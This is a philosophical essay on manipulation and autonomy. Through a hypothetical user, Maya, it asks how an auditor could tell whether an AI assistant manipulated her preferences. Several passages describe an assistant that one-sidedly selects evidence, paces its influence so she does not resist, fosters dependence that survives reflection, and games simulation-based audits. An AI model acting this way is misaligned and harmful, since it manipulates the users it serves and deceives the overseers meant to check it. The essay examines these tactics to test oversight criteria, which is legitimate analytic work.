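Frankfurt was never persuaded that a bad history could disqualify an attitude. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) reports that Frankfurt held even the most invasively manipulated person responsible, as long as she had the right higher-order attitudes to the desires that moved her. But in a 1975 exchange, Frankfurt distinguished two ways in which an imagined being, half devil and half neurologist, could interfere with someone. He thought she would not be free if it kept adjusting her thoughts as she went along, but he saw no reason why she could not act freely if it gave her a stable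 character and then left her alone.

Michael McKenna made the case against a historical requirement on responsibility with the example of Suzy Instant, a woman who comes into existence as an adult with the character and apparent memories of an ordinary person. She has no personal history, but once she starts making decisions, it is hard to say what she lacks that would make her less responsible for them than a duplicate who grew up in the normal way. If she is responsible, responsibility can't require a past of the right sort.

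A negative historicist can accept that about Suzy, because she had no capacities to bypass before she existed. Beth did have capacities and values, and the dean's psychologists destroyed some of those values. But a coherentist can still answer, as with the hypnotist's patient, that the dean wronged the earlier Beth and that the later Beth governs herself as well as Suzy does. People who share Mele's outlook will reply that someone who runs her life on the dean's values is not running it herself, however well she does it.

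Talbert defends the non-historical view with another version of the story, also Mele's, in which manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, her victim can reasonably blame her, because we blame people for the ill will they show us, and Beth bears ill will wherever it came from.

This is persuasive as an account of blame, but it doesn't carry over easily to Maya, because nobody proposes to blame her for anything. Her preference matters in the audit because the developer can point to it as a reason to leave the arrangement alone. The developer would then be relying on a preference it profited from producing. That gives the auditor a reason to care about the preference's origin, even if Manson's victims have no comparable reason.

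Frankfurt's point about continued interference could also apply to Maya. The assistant has not given her a stable character and then left her alone. If her contentment lasts only while it talks to her every day, she looks more like the person the devil keeps adjusting. It is unclear whether conversation can count as this kind of interference, though, because Frankfurt was discussing direct alterations of the mind.

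### Sripada's experiment

Philosophers on both sides appeal to the intuition that manipulated people are unfree. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, investigated what produces this intuition. He gave 240 people, recruited online, a story about a man called Bill who hates a Mrs White. Bill thinks the matter over calmly, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses having done so. Participants also read about Dr Z, an expert at indoctrination who planned to take an infant from an orphanage and raise him to kill Mrs White. In the version half of the participants read, Dr Z did this to Bill, who never found out. In the other version, a family adopted Bill at the last minute instead, and he came to hate Mrs White by chance.

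When Dr Z had played no part, 91% of participants agreed that Bill killed Mrs White of his own free will, compared with 36% when Dr Z had raised him. Participants also rated six statements about possible damage to Bill. Three were about corrupted information, for example that his upbringing had kept him ignorant of non-violent ways of acting. The other three were about whether the killing clashed with who Bill was deep down. In Sripada's statistical model, these two kinds of perceived damage accounted for 82% of the effect of manipulation on judgements of free will, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant.

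In a second study, another 120 people read the manipulated version with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and was under no irresistible impulse. Average agreement with the statements about corrupted information dropped from 63% to 30%, and this time 66% said he acted of his own free will. Sripada concluded that people object to manipulation because of the damage they think it does, and that theories of freedom don't need extra conditions about history.

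The second study is good evidence that perceived damage matters a great deal, because adding one paragraph about Bill's mind changed many verdicts while his history stayed the same. The conclusion that history adds nothing is less well supported. Several of the statements meant to measure damage also mention history, including that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to" and that he had been denied any chance to learn the truth. A participant could agree with these just to object to Dr. Z's scheme, and the analysis would count that as a belief about damage. Participants might also have decided first that Bill was unfree, then agreed with whatever seemed to fit. And 66% is still well below 91%. Sripada attributes nearly all of that gap to readers who continued to think that the killing clashed with the real Bill, but the statements that measured this include the one that he killed "only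 because Dr. Z wanted him to".

If Sripada is mostly right, an auditor can find out a good deal without reconstructing the past. She can look for present signs of corrupted information by checking whether Maya knows what the degree would cost, or can describe a way of managing her money without the assistant. A person who knows all this may still have been manipulated, as Bill had been in the second study, but a third of the participants in that study thought so little of his knowledge that they would not call him free.

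### Evidence of the past

A historical criterion requires evidence about how Maya's preference arose, and her own account may not be reliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly have influenced anyone. They thought this was why observers who had only heard a situation described tended to name the same causes as the participants.

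Later researchers have disputed how much this shows. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and settled on the last pair if it seemed no worse than the others. A shopper who did this was right to say she was comparing quality, even though the order affected the result. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts fairly well while they are thinking, but do much worse when asked afterwards why they did something. So what Maya wrote to a friend in March, when she was wavering, is better evidence than the explanation she gives the auditor in December.

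The pessimistic reading has nonetheless lasted. Sripada considers it well supported that people are unreliable about which features of a situation drive their reactions, and he suspects the same of his own participants. If asked why Bill was unfree, they might have said that another man had caused his desires, when their verdicts depended on the damage they imagined. An auditor who reads the transcripts and feels sure that the assistant manipulated Maya could be similarly mistaken about why she thinks so. Matheson has an ideal narrator tell his story because people so often mistake their own motives. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman raises the difficulty against his own kind of theory, since a conception of autonomy built on self-reflection appears to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

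Someone who does not know what caused her preference cannot tell an auditor, however honest she is. She will usually give an answer anyway, as the choice-blindness experiments showed, and the auditor will have no sign that it is a guess. Other people can help a little. For example, Maya's sister may remember when Maya stopped talking about university. Conversation logs, where they exist, show what the assistant wrote, but not which of its messages influenced her preference.

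Even a professional examination of a person's present state can miss manipulation in their past. *Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025) discusses Heaven's Gate, an American cult in which several men sought castration to leave their human desires behind. A psychiatrist who assessed one of them reported no psychotic symptoms, no impulsiveness and no extreme beliefs apart from the wish itself, which he described as "authentic, long-standing, and nonpsychotic". His observations may all have been accurate, but if Metz is right about how the cult produced such wishes, he still mistook a manipulated wish for an autonomous one.

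### Influence that works through reasoning

Historical evidence is harder for an overseer to get than an interview, but a manipulator can still plan around it. He can coach Maya's answers, but he can't change what has already happened to her. If he knows beforehand that the overseer will look for bypassing, however, he can choose methods of influence that avoid it.

Gorin shows that manipulation can work without bypassing or subverting a person's rational capacities, though many philosophers have held that it always does one or the other. By rational capacities he means the abilities to revise one's beliefs logically, to weigh options against one's values, to adjust both in the light of new information, and to act on the result. The dean's psychologists plainly bypass Beth's capacities. In Gorin's example, however, a presidential candidate named Jones privately doubts that God exists but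 quotes Scripture at every rally to win religious voters. The trick depends on the voters' ability to reason. They infer that Jones is like them, which, given their values, is a reason to vote for him.

Jones gets his result from a false belief, so one could answer that he has subverted their reasoning without bypassing it. Gorin therefore adds a candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming and knows that she can't win on it. She commissions polls, adopts the most popular position on every other issue, argues for these positions persuasively and wins. She then enacts environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular positions were also correct. Her voters then had good reasons, understood them and acted on them, yet she still seems to have manipulated them. This is possible because a manipulator chooses reasons for their effect, and good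 reasons are sometimes the most effective.

A defender of the bypassing criterion may object that Gorin's conclusion is about manipulation rather than autonomy, and that a voter's support for Green's popular policies could be entirely her own even if Green had ulterior motives for offering them. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't help an overseer much, because a test for bypassing will pass Green along with every honest candidate. In Gorin's simplest case, which is closer to Maya's, someone gives you sensible advice and sound arguments for two months only so that you will believe an enormous lie at the end. If Maya's assistant gave her excellent advice about her budget in the spring, and as a result she never checked what it told her about university in the autumn, the auditor would find nothing wrong with any message from the spring.

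Selecting the evidence works just as well and requires no lie at all. Suppose that twenty true considerations bear on whether the degree would be worth it, ten on each side, and that each one independently doubles the odds in its own direction. If Maya starts at even odds and hears all twenty, she ends at even odds. If the assistant mentions only five of the considerations against, the odds against the degree become

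$$2^5 : 1 = 32 : 1$$

which is a probability of about 97%. Maya has handled each fact correctly. Her mistake is to treat the five as though they had simply come up, when the assistant would have found five whether or not the degree was a good idea. Nor would checking the messages for accuracy reveal the problem. To see it, the auditor would need her own list of what the assistant might have said.

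The theorist could broaden the definition of bypassing to include withholding facts someone needs to control her attitudes. The broader definition covers the case of the five one-sided facts, but every adviser leaves things out, and most choose what to mention partly for its effect. The auditor would then have to judge which omissions mattered, and could no longer settle the question by checking for methods such as hypnosis. A narrow definition is easier to check, but an influencer can also learn from it exactly which methods to avoid.

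### Slow indoctrination

Metz argues that philosophers have not discussed the kind of manipulation that many cults practise. In Mele's example Beth changes overnight, but real brainwashing is slow and messy, and people can resist it. It seems to work poorly for recruiting strangers and better for keeping existing members. If a group increases the pressure too quickly, people leave, and those who remain have more and more to lose by leaving. One former member said the group asks you to betray yourself so gradually that you never notice.

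According to Metz, such a group damages a person's sense of being someone who can and should make decisions. He calls this damage *unlearning agency*. Heaven's Gate gave its members a notebook with instructions for every task, down to the size of the pancakes and how to cut them. A partner accompanied them whenever they went out and supervised their phone calls. Members continued to reason about means and ends, but they had lost confidence in their right to choose the ends, and many came to want no preferences of their own.

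This case is difficult for Christman's condition about resistance. People who resist tend to leave, so an auditor who interviewed the remaining members would meet those who had resisted least. An influencer that wants to keep people can find the fastest pace of influence to which they still don't object. An AI system trained to maximise continued use could find that pace by trial and error, without anyone designing it to, since users it pushes too hard stop using it. Christman would reply that factors which inhibit reflection explain the lack of resistance. That reply is plausible for a cult with minders and a ban on independent thought, but in Maya's year the only such factors might be that the assistant was always available and always agreed with her doubts.

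It is also unclear whether Mele's conditions cover the case. The members' capacities were under pressure but still worked, and some members used them to leave. The resulting values were not always permanent, either. Metz reports that people have got out with the help of a secret friendship by telephone, or by listening to forbidden music. Perhaps these count as extraordinary circumstances, in which case the values were unsheddable in Mele's sense.

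Metz's own description gives the auditor more to check, because a lost sense of competence is a fact about the present. He adds that the damage comes in degrees and can be limited to one area of life. Someone might regard herself as incapable of deciding about money but capable of deciding about her health. Maya ends up almost exactly like this in the bad version of her year, and the auditor could ask her whether she thinks she could manage her finances if she had to. In the benign version, where bookkeeping merely bores her, she would presumably say yes. The question is less reliable once the influencer knows about it, because an assistant could tell Maya every week how capable she is without ever leaving her a decision that would test this.

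### Grading change by self-determination

Nora Ammann, who writes on AI alignment, has proposed that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determined the process herself and remained able to slow, stop or redirect it. Her criterion is meant to assess only the process, so it doesn't depend on whether the new values are good.

Ammann illustrates the proposal with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommendation algorithm keeps recommending jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody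 forced it, but Finley did not set out to change, and the company behind the algorithm had its own commercial reasons for what it showed. Ammann presents the proposal as a starting point and still wants to test it on parenting and education.

A scale suits Maya's case better than a verdict of bypassed or not bypassed, and parts of it are easy to observe. The auditor can check who first raised the question of dropping university, whether Maya had asked for help in deciding, and whether the assistant dropped the subject when she asked it to. But an influencer can easily satisfy each of these measures. An assistant can wait until Maya raises a doubt herself, which she is bound to do in a year of daily conversation, and then ask whether she would like to talk it through.

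The ability to change course is the more promising half of the proposal, but it is harder to measure. If Maya never tried to stop, the record doesn't show whether she could have. A developer could pause the assistant for a randomly chosen group of users and compare how many return to their old plans with how many do so in a group whose conversations continue. If more of the paused users returned, that would suggest that continued conversation was holding people to their new course, though it would be weak evidence about Maya in particular. If the groups didn't differ, the result wouldn't show whether people had freely changed their minds or their old wishes were gone, because people don't go back in either case.

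Being able to leave also doesn't always indicate self-determination. A drinker who checks herself into a clinic that makes leaving difficult gives up some of her power to change course, but she may be more in charge of her life as a result. Maya, by contrast, could have closed the app on any day, but a developer gives up very little by including a "stop" button if the assistant has learned to keep people from wanting to press it.

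## Non-alienation under hypothetical reflection

John Christman's *The Politics of Persons* (2009) drops his earlier condition about resistance and asks whether someone would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on it in light of its history. By December Maya may have no wish to press a "stop" button, but her contentment doesn't reveal what she would think of the year if she looked back over it carefully. The auditor has to know the outcome of a reflection that may never take place, though no longer has to guess how Maya would have reacted in March.

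### Christman's five conditions

The criterion applies to a person's basic organising values and commitments. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its conditions in full. In paraphrase, a person is autonomous with respect to such a value if:

1. she has the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive competence to form effective intentions to act on it;
2. she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
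3. supposing that she reflected on it at length, under a variety of conditions and with an adequate description of how it arose,
4. she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life;
5. no distorting factor would constrain that reflection.

Maya meets the two competence conditions in both versions of her year, even the bad one, where she no longer trusts herself with money. The relevant competence is the ability to act on the value under examination, and she can still hand over her finances. A preference about bookkeeping may not count as an organising commitment, though. Giving up university is a better candidate, and in the bad version both choices may belong to a larger commitment to leave decisions to the assistant.

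For the remaining conditions, the auditor has to imagine Maya reviewing the year several times, in different moods, with a fair account of what the assistant did. In the benign version, she would probably recognise the reasoning as her own and be untroubled. In the bad version, she might see how the assistant encouraged every doubt and want her old plan back, or she might decide that it had helped her.

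Either reaction is possible because the criterion concerns Maya's attitude to her new values, not to the process that produced them. Christman explains in his earlier chapter on self-knowledge that someone can think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the person she became. So Maya could meet the criterion even if she were furious with the developer.

Christman chose hypothetical reflection because a capacity to reflect seemed too weak. Someone might have that capacity, never use it, and keep acting from traits she would find unacceptable if she reflected on them. His example is a revolutionary whose devotion comes entirely from having been tortured by kidnappers, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disown her cause on learning where her devotion came from, her autonomy is in question even before she learns it.

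### Staging the reflection

If Maya hasn't reflected on the record, the auditor could have her spend a week doing so, but that would be an intervention in her life as well as a measurement. Christman gives the example of a couple at breakfast. One of them announces that she has been reconsidering the value of the relationship and her commitment to it. Even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. Examining a commitment privately can also weaken it. If Maya lost her enthusiasm for the new arrangement after a week of questioning, the auditor would not know whether the questioning had revealed a problem or created one.

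Someone also has to write the "adequate description" of the year. They could write that the assistant "supported Maya's doubts" or that it "talked her out of university." Both might be defensible, and she could react differently to each.

Christman also requires that the reflection be free of distorting factors, such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation, and an education that left someone hardly able to raise questions. He describes these factors as ones that guarantee a particular result. Read strictly, the condition rules out very few influences. One that made Maya approve of her choice nineteen times out of twenty would be allowed, because it doesn't guarantee her approval. If the condition also covers influences that only make one result more likely, it covers most of what has happened to her. To judge how strongly an influence would affect her reflection, the auditor would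 have to know how the reflection would have gone without it, which is another counterfactual.

Distortion can also produce alienation where there should be none. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's Jude, who is married but in love with his cousin Sue. Influenced by his religious upbringing, Jude persuades himself on reflection that he feels only friendly concern for her, and so becomes alienated from an emotion that is deeply his own. One calls the upbringing a distorting factor because one already believes that the love is Jude's own. An auditor who doesn't yet know which of Maya's values are her own can't argue this way.

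The essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and nobody is using it to manipulate them. If you are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too, you may now regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it you would regard egoism as an insight. What you would value after ideal reflection depends on whether that reflection includes reading the book, and neither your present view nor your later one is a neutral basis for deciding whether it should.

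### Reflections that end differently

The same problem arises in theories of well-being. According to "full information" theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy, 1999) quotes Peter Railton's formula, which appeals to a standpoint "fully and vividly informed" and free of cognitive error.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices such as that between a religious and a secular life. Each choice would make you a somewhat different person, with different loves and hates, and you would come to value some of what you had chosen. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would need the sensibilities that belong to each. She would have to be so adaptable that she had no independent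 personality left on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that an ordinary person need care what such an adviser wants. Someone with little empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of a very empathetic adviser.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, likewise calls the approach unworkable. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument as a choice between two kinds of adviser. A "serial" adviser lives one possible life after another and remembers them all, so she can't live the later ones as someone without those memories would. An "amnesia" adviser forgets each life before starting the next, but her verdicts may contradict one another, and something else has to weigh them.

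These arguments don't prove that a fully informed adviser is impossible. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the idea leads to vexing problems, and he points out that her objections don't apply to theories with a more modest standard, such as everything the person is capable of knowing. Murphy made a similar suggestion, which Gwern quotes. Christman's standard is modest in this way because it requires Maya to consider one commitment at a time in light of its history, without first living every life she might have had.

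But even modest reflection can lead to different conclusions from the same facts, depending on the order in which a person considers them. Suppose Maya first asks why she wanted to go to university, concludes that it was mostly to please her parents, and only then reads the transcripts in which the assistant discouraged her. She may see the discouragement as help in noticing something true. If she reads the transcripts first, she may lose her trust in the assistant and then dismiss the thought about her parents as something it planted.

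This wouldn't happen if reflection only gave Maya information that she weighed by fixed standards. In the example of the twenty considerations, the final odds are a product, which doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Order matters when the early steps of reflection change the standards she applies to the later ones.

Christman's requirement of "a variety of conditions" allows for this, but doesn't say how many of the reflections may end in alienation. Let *r* stand for one permissible course of reflection, *a*(*r*) equal 1 if it ends in alienation and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*(*r*) be the weight it deserves, with all the weights adding up to 1. The extent to which Maya would be alienated is then

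$$D=\sum_r w(r)\,a(r)$$

If *D* must be exactly zero, hardly any value passes, since some unlucky sequence of thoughts could turn a person against almost anything. A less strict threshold requires a choice of weights. One could weight each course of reflection by how likely Maya is to follow it, but then an assistant could lower *D* by keeping her away from the thoughts that would trouble her. Fixed weights would prevent that, but somebody has to choose them, and Maya can't rely on her own values to do so if reflection would change those values.

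### How much repeated answers vary

People also change their answers when nobody has given them new information. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as their dependants, past crimes and expected years of life after the transplant. Each participant completed three to five sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks, and six pairs of patients recurred twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study by some of the same researchers, found a similar rate of around 10–18% for controversial scenarios.

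People who took longer to answer also tended to give slightly less stable answers, even after Keswani and colleagues controlled for how hard each person seemed to find the choice. Spending time on a survey question is very different from sustained reflection, but the result counts against assuming that people who think for longer reach a more settled view.

An auditor could reduce the noise by asking more than once. If Maya departed from her usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of five answers would differ from it only about 6% of the time. But repeated questioning can change how people decide. The participants who answered repeated pairs most consistently came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over the sessions. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them, and no one could tell which from their choices alone. An auditor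 who saw the same change in Maya should trust her early answers if she was tired and her later ones if she had learned something.

These were laypeople making hypothetical choices about strangers, and someone's plan for her own life may be much steadier.

### How much alienation is too much

Quante objects that Christman never makes clear how strong the alienation has to be. A person who is merely alienated from a trait rejects it but carries on, whereas one who is *deeply* alienated rejects it so violently that she loses her unity and her capacity to act. If only deep alienation disqualifies a value, the criterion is too weak, since Maya could detest what she had become and still meet it. If every reservation disqualifies it, the criterion is as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement Christman wanted to avoid requiring, and Maya might fail even in the benign version because she feels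 a pang whenever she passes the university.

The best reply is that alienation, as Christman describes it, is much stronger than a pang of regret but doesn't require a breakdown. An alienated person feels constrained by the trait and decidedly wants to be rid of it. Christman sometimes writes as if alienation left people unable to present a settled self to others, so Quante has textual grounds for his complaint, but the theory doesn't need that claim. The boundary remains vague, as it does for most psychological conditions. This is a bigger problem for the auditor, who has to set a threshold and will get false passes if it is too high or false fails if it is too low.

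Quante's deeper objection is that someone who judges whether a trait of hers is bad is exercising her autonomy, whatever she concludes. He would base autonomy on her capacity for critical self-evaluation, which he proposes to presume people have until someone gives a reason for doubt. Christman can answer with an addict who sees exactly what his craving is doing to him but can't resist it. The addict's capacity for self-evaluation is intact, but he still doesn't govern the craving.

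### Who speaks for Maya

A review of Christman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a political objection. If hypothetical reflection is enough, people who have never asked themselves how to live can be fully autonomous, as long as they would have been content with the answer. The reviewer finds this requirement too weak and wants at least some actual reflection. Christman also insists that people should be able to speak for themselves in public life, but his criterion lets others decide for a person what she would have thought.

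One can reply that what makes a preference Maya's own is a separate question from who may judge whether it is. A doctor can estimate what an unconscious patient would have wanted without substituting the doctor's own values, and facts about the patient make that estimate right or wrong. Christman himself holds that citizens should count as the representatives of their own values even when they lack the self-knowledge that theories of autonomy seem to require. If the criterion required actual reflection, the auditor would still have to judge whether Maya had reflected enough. The assistant could also easily arrange for Maya to meet that requirement, for example by giving her a guided journal in which she reconsiders her choices every Sunday.

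This reply holds up as a defence of the criterion, but it leaves a practical danger. An auditor may misread what Maya says, but her words are at least some evidence, and there are none if she hasn't reflected. An auditor who dislikes AI assistants can then claim that she would have been horrified, and a developer that she would have been grateful, without either risking contradiction. Better judgement doesn't entirely solve this, as Quante explains, because an onlooker who imagines Maya's reflection has to use either Maya's own standards or general ones. The assistant may already have influenced Maya's standards. General standards may be sounder, but the result is then no longer about Maya in particular.

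### Making a value survive reflection

A criterion can resist manipulation in two ways. It is *hard to fake* if an influencer can seldom make it appear to hold when it doesn't. It is *hard to satisfy by objectionable means* if an influencer who treats people badly seldom makes it really hold. The argument that nobody can manipulate a reflection that nobody can observe confuses these two properties. There is some truth in the argument, because the assistant can coach Maya's answer to a question that it expects, but it gets no reward signal from thoughts that she never has.

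The assistant could fake non-alienation by teaching Maya to say that she had made her peace with the year, although she would recoil if she thought it through. To satisfy the criterion, it would have to change how she would feel when she thought it through. Suppose it spends the year praising her for letting go of ambition until this becomes the centre of her life. She chooses friends who admire her for this, and believes her happiness began the month she gave up university. If she then read the transcripts, she would be thankful that the assistant had persisted. *D* is close to zero under any weighting of the possible reflections, so she meets the criterion and a test that passed her would be correct.

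Christman's criterion has the same weakness as Frankfurt's, but it is harder to exploit. To satisfy it, the hypnotist who installs a desire and an endorsement of it must also ensure that his patient would keep the desire after learning what he did. This excludes much crude manipulation, including what the kidnappers did to the revolutionary if she would disown her cause on finding out. It doesn't exclude manipulation that also trains people to forgive being manipulated. And since alienation requires Maya both to feel and to judge that her new values are unacceptable, an assistant can prevent it by wearing down her indignation, even if she still judges the values unacceptable.

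Christman could answer that a value entrenched so deeply is a distorting factor, because it guarantees that reflection will approve of it. But a parent's love for a child is just as certain to survive reflection, and so are many people's religious commitments. According to the reviewer, Christman deliberately dropped the requirement that people be able to revise their deepest commitments, because some commitments define a person so completely that the requirement would be unrealistic. He therefore can't treat entrenchment alone as distortion. He could count entrenchment as distorting only when it came about in the wrong way, but then its history would disqualify the value whatever Maya thought of it. The criterion would then be historical, and the auditor would face the same difficulties as in looking for bypassing.

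Some philosophers regard this tolerance of manipulation as a merit. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, applies Christman's 1991 conditions to advertising and argues that manipulated desires can be autonomous if the person would accept the process behind them. In his example, Ricardo tells a news site he wants to read a wide range of viewpoints, but keeps returning to a few partisan outlets. The site then plays on his unconscious wish for sex appeal with advertisements that subtly associate it with wide reading, and he starts to read more widely. The site bypassed his reasoning to serve an aim he had stated, and he might not mind if he found out.

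Aylsworth claims only that this is possible. He allows that Ricardo might repudiate the desire, and he thinks most manipulative advertising fails because few people would accept a company's wish for profit as a reason to manipulate them. His argument about Ricardo is persuasive largely because Ricardo already wanted to read widely before the site did anything. Maya's assistant could instead lead her to value an untroubled life and then manipulate her in the service of that value. If both would accept what happened, the criterion does not distinguish between them, although only Ricardo's aim existed before the influence began.

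An assistant could foster attachments that survive reflection without knowing anything about Christman. Users are less likely to leave if their attachment would survive second thoughts. Training for continued use could therefore favour whatever makes an attachment survive reflection, even though the reflection itself is unobserved and never produces any reward. Non-alienation seems fairly hard to fake, but it is much easier to satisfy by objectionable means.

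### Predicting reflection with AI models

An auditor who can't have Maya reflect without changing her could use an AI model to simulate her reflection. The simulation could go through the year in a hundred orders, and Maya would not have to know. Its value would depend on how well such models predict the individual they represent.

Keswani and colleagues measured this for the far easier task of predicting kidney choices. They trained two kinds of small neural network on each participant's own answers, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small language model by today's standards, on everyone's pooled answers. The networks were wrong more often about people whose answers and apparent decision rules shifted between sessions. For one kind of network, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this unstable group than for the most stable one. The gap was smaller for GPT-2, at 5 points,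 but only because it predicted every group worse than the individual networks did.

When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors about the unstable group also grew with time in three of the four cases they examined. The whole study lasted no more than two weeks. A stronger model might do better, and richer data about people's reasons, which Keswani and colleagues recommend, might help. But improving the model wouldn't settle whether it should represent Maya as she was in January or as she is in December. A model trained on her recent conversations with the assistant might reproduce her loyalty to the assistant because the assistant helped shape those conversations.

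Researchers could check the kidney models' predictions against participants' actual choices, but nobody can check a prediction about a reflection that never occurs. The nearest substitute would be to invite a random sample of users to reflect at length, compare their conclusions with the model's predictions, and trust the model about everyone else if it did well. This would be worth doing, but it would only test predictions about staged reflection, which the staging might alter, among people willing to take part. Running the simulation a hundred times for Maya wouldn't solve the problem, since an error in the model would affect every run.

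The developer is best placed to build such a model because it holds the conversations, but it also profits from a favourable verdict. An independent auditor could build the model instead. However, if the auditor's model affected the assistant's reward, the assistant would gain a signal from reflections that never happen. It could then learn to turn Maya into someone whose simulated self approves, or to leave a record of the year that leads the model to predict approval regardless of what she would really have felt.

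## Whether a preference survives disclosure of how it was formed

The auditor could tell Maya what the assistant did during the year and see whether she still wants the same things, instead of simulating her reflection. Of the counterfactual criteria, this one is the closest to an experiment an overseer could run. Christman's condition covers many imagined reflections, but this test involves one real reflection, and Maya can report the result. How to interpret that result depends on how a preference's surviving disclosure is related to autonomy.

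### Covert influence

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, holds that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and that covert influence undermines it. An influence is covert in his sense when the explanation of someone's commitment is necessarily hidden from her, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew about it.

His main example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously in response to the options they have. The fox has lost interest in the grapes because they are out of reach, though he thinks it is because of their taste. He couldn't go on believing that they are sour if he saw that his only reason for believing it was that he couldn't reach them.

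Elster contrasted sour grapes with character planning, in which someone deliberately adjusts her wants to options she knows are limited. Maya would be doing this if she worked out that she couldn't afford the degree and set about learning to enjoy her present job. She and the fox both change their wants because an option is closed, but Colburn argues that only the fox's autonomy suffers, because the explanation for his change has to stay hidden from him, whereas Maya knows why she is changing and carries on. The difference can't be that the fox's change has causes, since Maya's does too, or that it is unconscious, since hunger and sleepiness usually arise unconsciously without making anyone less autonomous. Colburn also rejects the suggestion that higher-order preferences guide the planner but not the fox, because those preferences can be adaptive themselves, as they may be in Friedman's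 obedient wife.

An influencer can produce sour grapes in someone else. Maya is like the fox if the obstacles the assistant kept listing made the degree seem out of reach and she then decided that studying would have bored her anyway.

Alan Strudler describes manipulation in terms that resemble Colburn's. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he says that a manipulator changes someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. By "hidden" they mean that she isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it if she tried.

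These definitions can conflict. A shopping site's countdown that restarts whenever the customer reloads the page works only on customers who don't notice the restart, so it fits Strudler's formulation, but anyone who looked could find out. Conversely, Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because the placement is meant to work outside people's awareness. But if customers would still take the salad after reading a sign that explained the placement, it doesn't depend on their ignorance. A disclosure experiment can help show whether an influence *needs* to be hidden, as Colburn and Strudler require. To find out whether Maya could easily have discovered the influence, the auditor would look instead at what she was able to see.

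Not all manipulation is hidden, however. People commonly describe nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulative, though their targets almost always notice them. Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who openly plays on another person's guilt has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once the target knows about it, they argue, she can take it into account when she decides. That seems too optimistic about nagging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and whose aim is transparent, and parents do give in. Colburn and Strudler can accept that open manipulation exists, since neither claims that hidden influence is the only kind that matters. But no test based on disclosure would detect it. If the assistant had told Maya every morning that it wanted her to give up university, the auditor would have nothing to disclose,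 and Maya's preference would pass even if she had given in only because she was worn down.

### Disclosure beforehand and afterwards

Colburn's and Strudler's definitions concern what would have happened if the person had known about the influence while it was working. The auditor can only tell Maya afterwards. Whether her preference fades then is a different question from whether the influence would have failed if someone had disclosed it beforehand.

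Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp about a cosmetics brand called Pongo Peach, whose advertising plays on customers' unconscious desire for adventure. Openly telling adventurous people to buy the brand would be laughable, so the influence would fail if disclosed beforehand. But if a customer has used the brand for a year and likes how she looks in it, she may read about the campaign, not mind, and buy more. Her preference would then survive disclosure even though the influence was covert.

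If the criterion is that no covert influence produced the preference, a test that discloses afterwards can therefore go wrong in two ways.

| | Preference lasts when disclosed afterwards | Preference fades when disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence would have worked if disclosed beforehand** | Correct pass | False fail |
| **Influence would have failed if disclosed beforehand** | False pass | Correct fail |

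Colburn's account suggests a defence of the test. In another of Crisp's examples, a cinema makes its audience want ice cream by flashing single frames of it during a film, though most real attempts at subliminal advertising fail. Crisp points out that people might still want ice cream after learning about the frames, and Colburn replies that the explanation of their desire must then change. They may have found independent reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may disown the desire and experience it as a craving. So the auditor could say that a preference Maya still defends after disclosure has become her own, even if it was not before.

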